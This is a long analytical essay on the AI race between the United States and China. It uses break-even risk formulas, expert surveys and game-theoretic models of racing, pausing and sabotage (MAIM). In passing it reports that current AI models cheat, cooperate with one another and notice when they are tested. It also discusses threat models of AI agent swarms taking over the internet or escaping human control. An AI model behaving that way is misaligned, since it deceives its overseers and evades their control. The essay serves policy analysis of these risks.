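If a close contest makes developers careless, that can also be a reason to race for a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, wanted the United States to get well ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Amodei gave a related reason for restricting chip exports when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that he worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

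Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. But the model takes the lead as given, whereas a government has to gain one over a rival that is also trying to get ahead. If American spending leads China to spend more, both countries may develop AI faster without changing the gap between them.

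Going faster can even shrink the lead in time, which is what matters for safety. Suppose the United States is ahead by an amount of research that would take China two years. If both countries work twice as fast, China needs only one year to catch up. The plan therefore works best if the United States can pull ahead without speeding China up.

A large lead could also provoke the Chinese attack that Rendall and colleagues fear. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that China could see the lead as "a closing window," even if the United States sees it as a cushion. Rendall and colleagues point out that even without a Chinese attack, an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

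### Slowing down while staying ahead

In January 2026, Amodei argued that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September, he had decided that slower progress was necessary (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet.

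He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
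3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever other companies did. Under the plan, companies would keep training models, but Amodei wants them to take long enough to align and safeguard each one. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

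The difficulty with the plan is its treatment of China. Bauschard reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. An American lead of a few months would not allow a slowdown of a year or two, so either the lead must grow or China must slow down as well. Amodei wants to withhold chips from China to protect the lead, but the controls also antagonise the government whose cooperation he needs for the third step. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

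Parrack argues, however, that the United States could slow down for a while and still recover its position, and might lose little or no speed overall. As AI does more of the research, computing power becomes a substitute for researchers, so a country with nine times as much could run far more AI researchers and experiments at once. Anthropic has also called computing power the most important ingredient in developing leading models. Parrack's argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies did not, or if export controls failed. The ability to speed up so easily is also a concern for alignment, because a country that abandoned its slowdown could pass through the most dangerous stage very quickly.

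Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". But Amodei does assume that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, and the dispute is over whether they would manage that in a race.

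### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Some people defend speed by arguing that researchers cannot make a system safe until they have a similar one to study. There is a good deal of truth in this. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

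He now draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". They cheat, cooperate with one another and notice when they are being tested, so researchers have plenty to study without building anything stronger. The prospect of learning more from the next model cannot by itself justify building it, because the same reason will apply to every model up to the one that people cannot control. The decision to continue should depend on whether researchers are running out of useful things to learn from the models they have, and there is little sign of that.

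The argument also justifies building advanced models more than racing to build them. Researchers could study each new model for longer if nobody was about to overtake them. Racing helps only if it puts a more careful developer in front, or if careful research would otherwise stop for lack of money.

### Knowing when to stop

Aschenbrenner's plan and Amodei's both depend on the leader in the race recognising when to slow down. To do that, the leader would need to know how dangerous its next system was, and tests before release have so far been unreliable. It could slow down too late because its last model had seemed safe.

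The leader would also need to know how much of its lead it could safely use for alignment work. Rivals have good reasons to hide their progress, and so do intelligence agencies to assume the worst. If the United States were eighteen months ahead but believed it was only three months ahead, it might skip a year of alignment work that it had time to do. Openness about capabilities would make a race safer in cases like this.

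Even a leader that knew all this might not stop. The Manhattan Project's scientists began work because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left, but the project continued. By then the United States had a war with Japan to finish, a large investment to justify and a future rival in the Soviet Union. A country leading in AI would probably have equally good reasons to continue. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration, which seeks global dominance in AI, has shown little concern about alignment.

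Companies have strong reasons too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pace for the industry. Karpf doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If hardly any evidence would change Amodei's mind, his promise to stop means little.

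In addition to that promise, Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Such a law would reduce the temptation for American companies to race, because their domestic rivals would have to slow down too. It would not bind China, so the American government would still have to decide how much risk to accept to stay ahead.

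## The probability at which winning becomes worse than losing

How much risk a government should accept to stay ahead depends on how good winning would be and how bad losing or a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues put all three on one scale, on which a safe win is worth 1. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (it makes no difference who wins) to 1 (the winner gets everything). Catastrophe is worth −*C*, so a *C* of 10 means that catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good.

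These values give a break-even probability, the chance of misalignment above which a state would be better off not winning. The calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured *W* or *C*, and it ignores partial failures by treating every alignment failure as a catastrophe for everyone.

### If the rival's system would be safe

Suppose that a state which wins the race has a probability *p* of building a misaligned system. On average it can expect (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *C*, which simplifies to 1 − *p*(1 + *C*). If it lets the rival win, and the rival's system is certain to be safe, it gets 1 − *W*. Winning is therefore worse than losing when

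*p* > *W* / (1 + *C*)

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the break-even probability is 50 per cent when *C* is 1, 9.1 per cent when *C* is 10 and about 1 per cent when *C* is 100. If the loser would keep half the value of a safe win, each of these figures halves.

The denominator, 1 + *C*, is the whole drop from a safe win to a catastrophe. The numerator, *W*, is the part of that drop that a state suffers by coming second. So a state that thinks defeat would take it one-eleventh of the way to catastrophe should accept up to a one-in-eleven risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat.

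In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *C* is 0. An enmity of 1 corresponds to a *W* of 1, so the break-even probability is 100 per cent, which is why a team could rationally run a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow higher values of *C*. At the 15 per cent risk they assume for a racing state, winning becomes worse than a safe loss once *C* exceeds about 5.7, even if the winner takes everything.

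### If the rival might fail too

A rival that is also racing may well lose control of its own system. Let *q* be the probability that it does. Standing aside is now worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*) − *qC*, and winning is worse only if

*p* − *q* > *W*(1 − *q*) / (1 + *C*)

If *W* is 1, *C* is 10 and *q* is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is about 8 percentage points, so *p* must exceed about 18 per cent for winning to be worse than losing. This break-even probability is double the earlier one, although the state's own system is no safer. If *p* equals *q*, the left-hand side is zero, so winning is never worse than losing.

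It is hard to use the no-winner argument to persuade one state to stop by itself. A government could accept that racing carries a 60 per cent risk of killing everyone and still have no reason to let an equally reckless rival go first. The risk would be 60 per cent whichever state won, and by winning, the government would gain the benefits of superintelligence in the other 40 per cent of cases. A high shared risk is still a reason for both sides to stop together.

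This holds however bad the catastrophe is. As *C* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches *p* > *q*. A state that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would step aside for a safer rival, but not for an equally dangerous one.

The formula also helps explain why some people who consider AI very dangerous keep building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Running a leading AI company is consistent with that estimate if he believes his competitors would be more likely to fail at alignment. But every developer can believe that its rivals are the riskier ones. If two rivals each put their own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 30 per cent, both will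 conclude that they have to win, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the risks.

Stepping aside might also make the rival safer, because a rival with nobody close behind it can take longer. If *q* fell from 10 to 2 per cent as a result, the break-even probability in the example would fall from 18 to 11 per cent. However, the arithmetic is based on the assumption that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also assume this but acknowledge that the loser might later build its own. Coming second would then not remove the danger from the loser's system.

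### If neither side builds

Most proponents of the argument want both sides to hold back. Let *V* be the value of a world in which neither builds superintelligence. If both race with even odds of winning and the same risk *p*, a race that goes well is a safe win half the time and a safe loss the other half, for an average of 1 − *W*/2. The race pays only if

*p* < (1 − *W*/2 − *V*) / (1 − *W*/2 + *C*)

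With *W* at 1 and *V* at 0.25, the limit is about 17 per cent when *C* is 1 and 2.4 per cent when *C* is 10. The table shows how much the break-even probability depends on the alternative to winning or racing, with the winner taking everything in every row.

| Alternative | *C* = 1 | *C* = 10 | *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival wins and its system is certainly safe | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| The rival wins and its system has a 10% chance of failing | 55% | 18% | 11% |
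| Neither side builds (*V* = 0.25) | 17% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

The last row depends heavily on *V*. A value of 0.25 places today's world a quarter of the way from subordination to supremacy. Anyone who places it halfway or higher should reject the race even if alignment were certain to succeed, because an even chance of supremacy or subordination is worth only 0.5. A moratorium that ended once alignment was solved would have a higher *V* than a permanent ban, because it would only delay the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, and thinks millions of people would die for each year of delay, would choose a lower *V*.

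The limit also depends on a state's odds of winning. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first and *C* is 10, its limit rises from 2.4 to about 5 per cent. Its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, could expect only 0.2 from a race even with no risk of misalignment, which is less than the 0.25 it gets if nobody builds. On these numbers the weaker state should want a mutual halt however safe the technology is, so it is the leader that needs persuading. Whether they would agree to one depends on what each expects the other to do.

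### What experts say the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the largest survey on this question, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

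Suppose *W* is 1 and *C* is 10. A researcher who gives the median answer of 5 per cent should prefer winning to letting a safe rival win, because 5 is below the threshold of 9.1, but should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, because 5 is above the threshold of 2.4. Someone who gives the mean answer of 16 per cent should prefer losing to a safe rival over winning, but should still prefer winning to losing to a rival with a 10 per cent chance of failing. So a typical answer in the survey supports a mutual halt much better than it supports stopping alone.

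Professional forecasters have been less worried. Grace and colleagues report a 2022 study in which "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. At 0.38 per cent, racing is worthwhile when *C* is 10 but not when *C* is 100. These forecasts are more than four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

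Newer surveys give higher numbers, but they are hard to compare with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, thought 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of over 100 billion dollars, which is far short of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the 2023 survey to the audience at a Harvard event about the danger. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean, probably largely because worried people are more likely to attend.

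Estimates from named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2018 comparison between AGI and the nuclear arms race. Geoffrey Hinton is at 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk at 10 to 30. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no figure (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

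### How weakly the numbers are grounded

The *p* in the formulas is the chance that a racing state's superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, and none of these estimates measures exactly that. The general survey question covers extinction by any route, including deliberate misuse, which pushes the answers above *p*. But the answers also allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and this lowers them. If a researcher answers 5 per cent because they see an even chance that superintelligence never arrives, their estimate of the risk if it does arrive is 10 per cent, above the 9.1 per cent threshold.

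The answers also suggest that respondents did not draw such distinctions carefully. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be the likelier of the two, yet the group that considered the narrower outcome gave the higher median. Ordinary people are less consistent still. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. (Those who saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave far lower answers.)

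Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to take the danger for granted. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and has taken a side on the race in an essay for Time. But the invitations gave few clues about the content, 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, and checks for biased participation found nothing that would change the results much. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners did not dominate the sample, but most of the answers came from people who had not thought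 hard about the subject.

A more basic objection is that nobody could know the answer. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days given a 10 per cent chance of rain, but Hubinger has no comparable record. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that a precise figure lends authority to a claim without data behind it. It also shows how easily such figures change as people repeat them, because it quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly and a few lines later gives the date as 2030.

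Estimates can also agree merely because they repeat the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question. The middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas the researchers' ran from 0 to 70. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. A minister who asked several chatbots for a second opinion would get a consensus that does not exist among experts.

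Gold and Shendruk are right that these figures are not measurements, but a government that decides to race is relying on an estimate even if it refuses to name one. If it races when *C* is 10 and the alternative is that nobody builds, it is acting as if it were at least 97.6 per cent sure of keeping control. Its critics can reasonably ask it to justify that confidence. Deep uncertainty does not justify using the lowest estimate either. A government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent should plan for the average, 25.5 per cent.

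### How bad defeat would be

The dispute over *C* matters at least as much as the dispute over *p*, and no experiment can settle it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. Someone who believed the phrase literally would consider defeat worse than extinction, and would accept any risk of extinction to avoid defeat. An official who would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent to avoid losing everything to a safe rival is implicitly setting *C* at 4.

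Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945. Some scientists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. If *W* had been 1, that limit would imply a *C* of about 333,000. But Germany had already surrendered, so the United States had less to lose by waiting. With *W* at 0.01, the same limit implies a *C* of about 3,300. Compton's caution may therefore be a weaker guide to how officials would behave in a close race. The scientists also had physical calculations suggesting that the real risk was below Compton's limit, and nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

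The usual argument for a very high *C* is that extinction would destroy the whole human future. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because survivors could rebuild. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits to not knowing how worried to be, but calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, even without counting future generations.

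Extinction is not necessarily infinitely worse than subordination. If it were, a state should submit to permanent foreign rule to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, which hardly anyone believes. Even if *C*, which measures how much worse extinction is, were infinite, it would not always favour halting development. Pandemics and nuclear war might also end humanity, so someone who thought superintelligence would prevent them could argue that building it was safer.

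The better argument for racing is that defeat could be nearly as bad as extinction. Aschenbrenner feared, among other things, that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule endure, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also destroy much of what people hope for from the future. Suppose a safe win is worth 10, defeat 0 and extinction −100. Defeat is then one-eleventh of the way down from victory to extinction, so the break-even probability against a safe rival is 9.1 per cent. If defeat means permanent tyranny and is worth −90, the break-even probability rises to 91 per cent, even though extinction is still worth −100.

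To reach a figure like that, however, a government must be almost certain that its rival's victory would bring permanent tyranny. If it puts the chance at one in five and otherwise values defeat at 0, the break-even probability is about 25 per cent. Eastern Europe spent four decades under Soviet domination and then recovered its independence, which it could not have done after a nuclear war that killed everyone. Superintelligence might make such a recovery impossible. But superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the winning country, so a government that takes tyranny seriously should lower the value it assigns to victory as well as to defeat.

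People within one country may also disagree about *C*. A ruler may regard defeat by a rival as almost as bad as extinction because they expect to lose power and perhaps be killed. Most citizens could expect to survive the same defeat, so the ruler could have good selfish reasons to run a risk that the population would refuse.

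## What two rival states would do

A government that has estimated the risk, the winner's advantage and the harm from a catastrophe still has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory studies choices like these, in which each side's best move depends on the other's.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is for State A and the second for State B. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

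| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

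Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real payoffs are more like these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing, and if both race, neither has a reason to stop alone. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. On these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than one in three.

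The no-winner argument can turn the first dilemma into the second because a state that races alone can also lose control of what it builds. Restraint becomes stable only when racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. If only a race between the two were worse than people thought, so that the 2s in the first table fell to 1, each state would still do better by racing, whatever the other did.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, calculates when the race becomes a trust dilemma, assuming that a state building alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose to a rival does not affect the threshold, because a state deciding whether to break a mutual halt has a rival that is holding back.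 It does affect how much trust a state needs before it will stop.

Both governments have to accept the argument, however. If only one does, the other still gains by racing alone.

### A model with four outcomes

In the model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its system is safe if it wins. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, a figure that the researchers base on expert surveys. The choice depends on the winner's advantage, *W*, and the cost of catastrophe, *C*, measured as before, and on two new quantities:

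- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is near 0 when the slightest lead decides the race, and higher when the result is harder to predict.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does.

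If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. If only one races, the gap shifts by 0.15 in its favour. When the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1, each has a 50 per cent chance if they make the same choice, but a state that races alone has an 82 per cent chance.

The model's formulas then give each state's expected payoff. For example, if *W* and *C* are both 1, a lone racer gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The table gives the payoffs for equal rivals when the winner takes everything:

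| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| *C* = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, where a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. Above about 8.9, each state does better to pause even if the other races, so both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. When *C* is 10, pausing while the other state races is only slightly better than racing too.

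Within the Trust range, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint varies widely with *C*. When *C* is 2, meaning that a state thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, it should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will pause too. This threshold falls to 48 per cent when *C* is 3, 20 per cent when it is 5 and 3 per cent when it is 8. At 8, a state needs hardly any evidence that its rival will pause.

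The fourth outcome, Subversion, can arise only if one state is ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the other values stay the same. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and still 62 per cent of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so it can be careful and remain the likely winner. The laggard's chance of winning is only 12 per cent if both pause, but 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses.

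If *C* is below about 1.4, both states race, though the leader does so only because the laggard does. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Catastrophe then happens only if the laggard wins and its system fails, so the risk is about 6 per cent instead of 15. Above about 3.6, both pause. With a gap this large, the result does not depend on trust at any value of *C*.

Both a smaller prize and a larger role for luck make it easier for equal rivals to pause:

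| *W* | σ | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If racing carried a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the figures in the first row would become about 0.6 and 21. A mutual pause would be stable at a lower *C*, but a state would need a much higher *C* to pause alone. This is because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed a racer gains, so a more reckless rival is also harder to beat. In reality, a state could take large risks and gain little speed.

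The model's assumptions also favor pausing. In the model, a state that pauses gives up a little speed and can then be certain of building a safe system. If nobody can make superintelligence safe in the time a pause allows, pausing is worth less than in the model. Assumptions like this one deserve a close look because Aguirre, whose institute wants a prohibition, co-wrote the paper.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. States choose only once, though a real state could pause now and race later. There are only two states, and the researchers expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a pause makes sense. Neither has the option of carrying on with extra precautions. Each knows how far ahead or behind it is, and the researchers suspect that uncertainty about this would make a pause easier to sustain. Each state also acts as a single decision-maker, whereas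 a president facing an election may not do what serves the country in the long run.

### RAND's simpler model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a less hopeful result in a report for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety, and exactly one of them succeeds. The country that succeeds gets a payoff *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff *B* from using the technology later. If only one accelerates, the slower country succeeds with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control.

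Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 1.8, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and in a trust dilemma if *c* is 3.

It never makes sense for a state to hold back alone, however high *c* is. Once its rival accelerates, a state suffers *c* whatever it does, so only the prize affects its choice. In the Roussel model, a careful state might still prevent a catastrophe by winning. The RAND assumption is more accurate if a reckless state can release a dangerous system even after losing the race.

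Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Suppose the expected gain from accelerating exceeds *c* by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the ordinary returns from a steady pace are at least 0.11 higher per round than those from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the returns must be at least 1 higher. A country that breaks an agreement also risks a permanent race in response, but that threat deters less when few rounds remain. An agreement could therefore weaken as AGI gets closer.

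Root (2026), another RAND analyst, has since looked at risks that build up over time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation.

### A race that defeats itself

These models let the prize and the danger vary separately, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger grows with the prize, because a decisive advantage would make loss of control both more likely and worse. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up through their own research or by stealing the leader's. A decisive advantage would therefore require a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

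A system that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten that country's survival, so the country's government might risk a limited strike on data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

According to this argument, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and construction. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Rivals could also erase the American lead by stealing the system, but preventing theft would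 give them more reason to attack.

A state that survived all this and kept control of its system would still face the danger of dictatorship at home, because a superintelligence would make a coup far easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, and that even imperfect verification could support an agreement. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

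In another example in the paper, restraint requires much more trust. The United States is about to complete a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It should go ahead unless it is more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back. Racing alone loses only a tenth of the value of restraint here, compared with most of it in the first example. A trust dilemma may therefore require very good verification if leaders think they have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control.

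### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage. That might require a very large lead, and a rival can stay close by stealing the leading model, training its own on that model's answers, or sabotaging the project. Building new weapons takes time, as Fearon also argued. Very rapid self-improvement by the AI might produce a large enough lead, but it would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

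They present their case against racing as a series of changes to the payoffs:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row is a trust dilemma. In the row before it, a state has nothing to lose by racing, since it does as well as it would by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Reaching a trust dilemma this way therefore depends on the final step's assumption that states could work together productively on safety and enforce their agreements. Under the no-winner argument, the risks that lower the value of a mutual race also apply to a state racing alone. Cutting that state's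 payoff from 4 to 2 would produce a trust dilemma more directly, without the assumption about cooperation.

This objection is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's argument. They say that racing is self-defeating if the advantage is decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there is less to win if it is not. But the advantage could also be large enough to tempt a state while the AI behind it is too weak to ruin everyone if it escaped. A government that expected a lasting economic and military edge, but not domination, could then compete without contradicting itself. It would have to be right about the danger, though, because AI that is only slightly better than a rival's could still be far more capable than the people trying to control it.

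### Sabotage as a third move

A state could also attack its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

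The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint is worth 3 and a sabotaged racer gets nothing. If the chance of sabotage is above 25 per cent, a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does. The two governments need not trust each other or agree about alignment. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. They see the standoff as a way to gain time rather than a permanent arrangement.

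The main doubt is whether states can see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. A state that misses such an advance may act too late, and one that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a threat may start a needless conflict. If each state fears the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

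False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival comes close to superintelligence in one year out of twenty, and spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and 10 per cent of the others. About two alarms in three would then be false.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also questions whether states could define clear red lines and whether sabotage could reliably stop progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that stronger cyber defences would leave missiles as the only credible threat. Better algorithms might eventually remove the need for huge data centres, which are the obvious targets.

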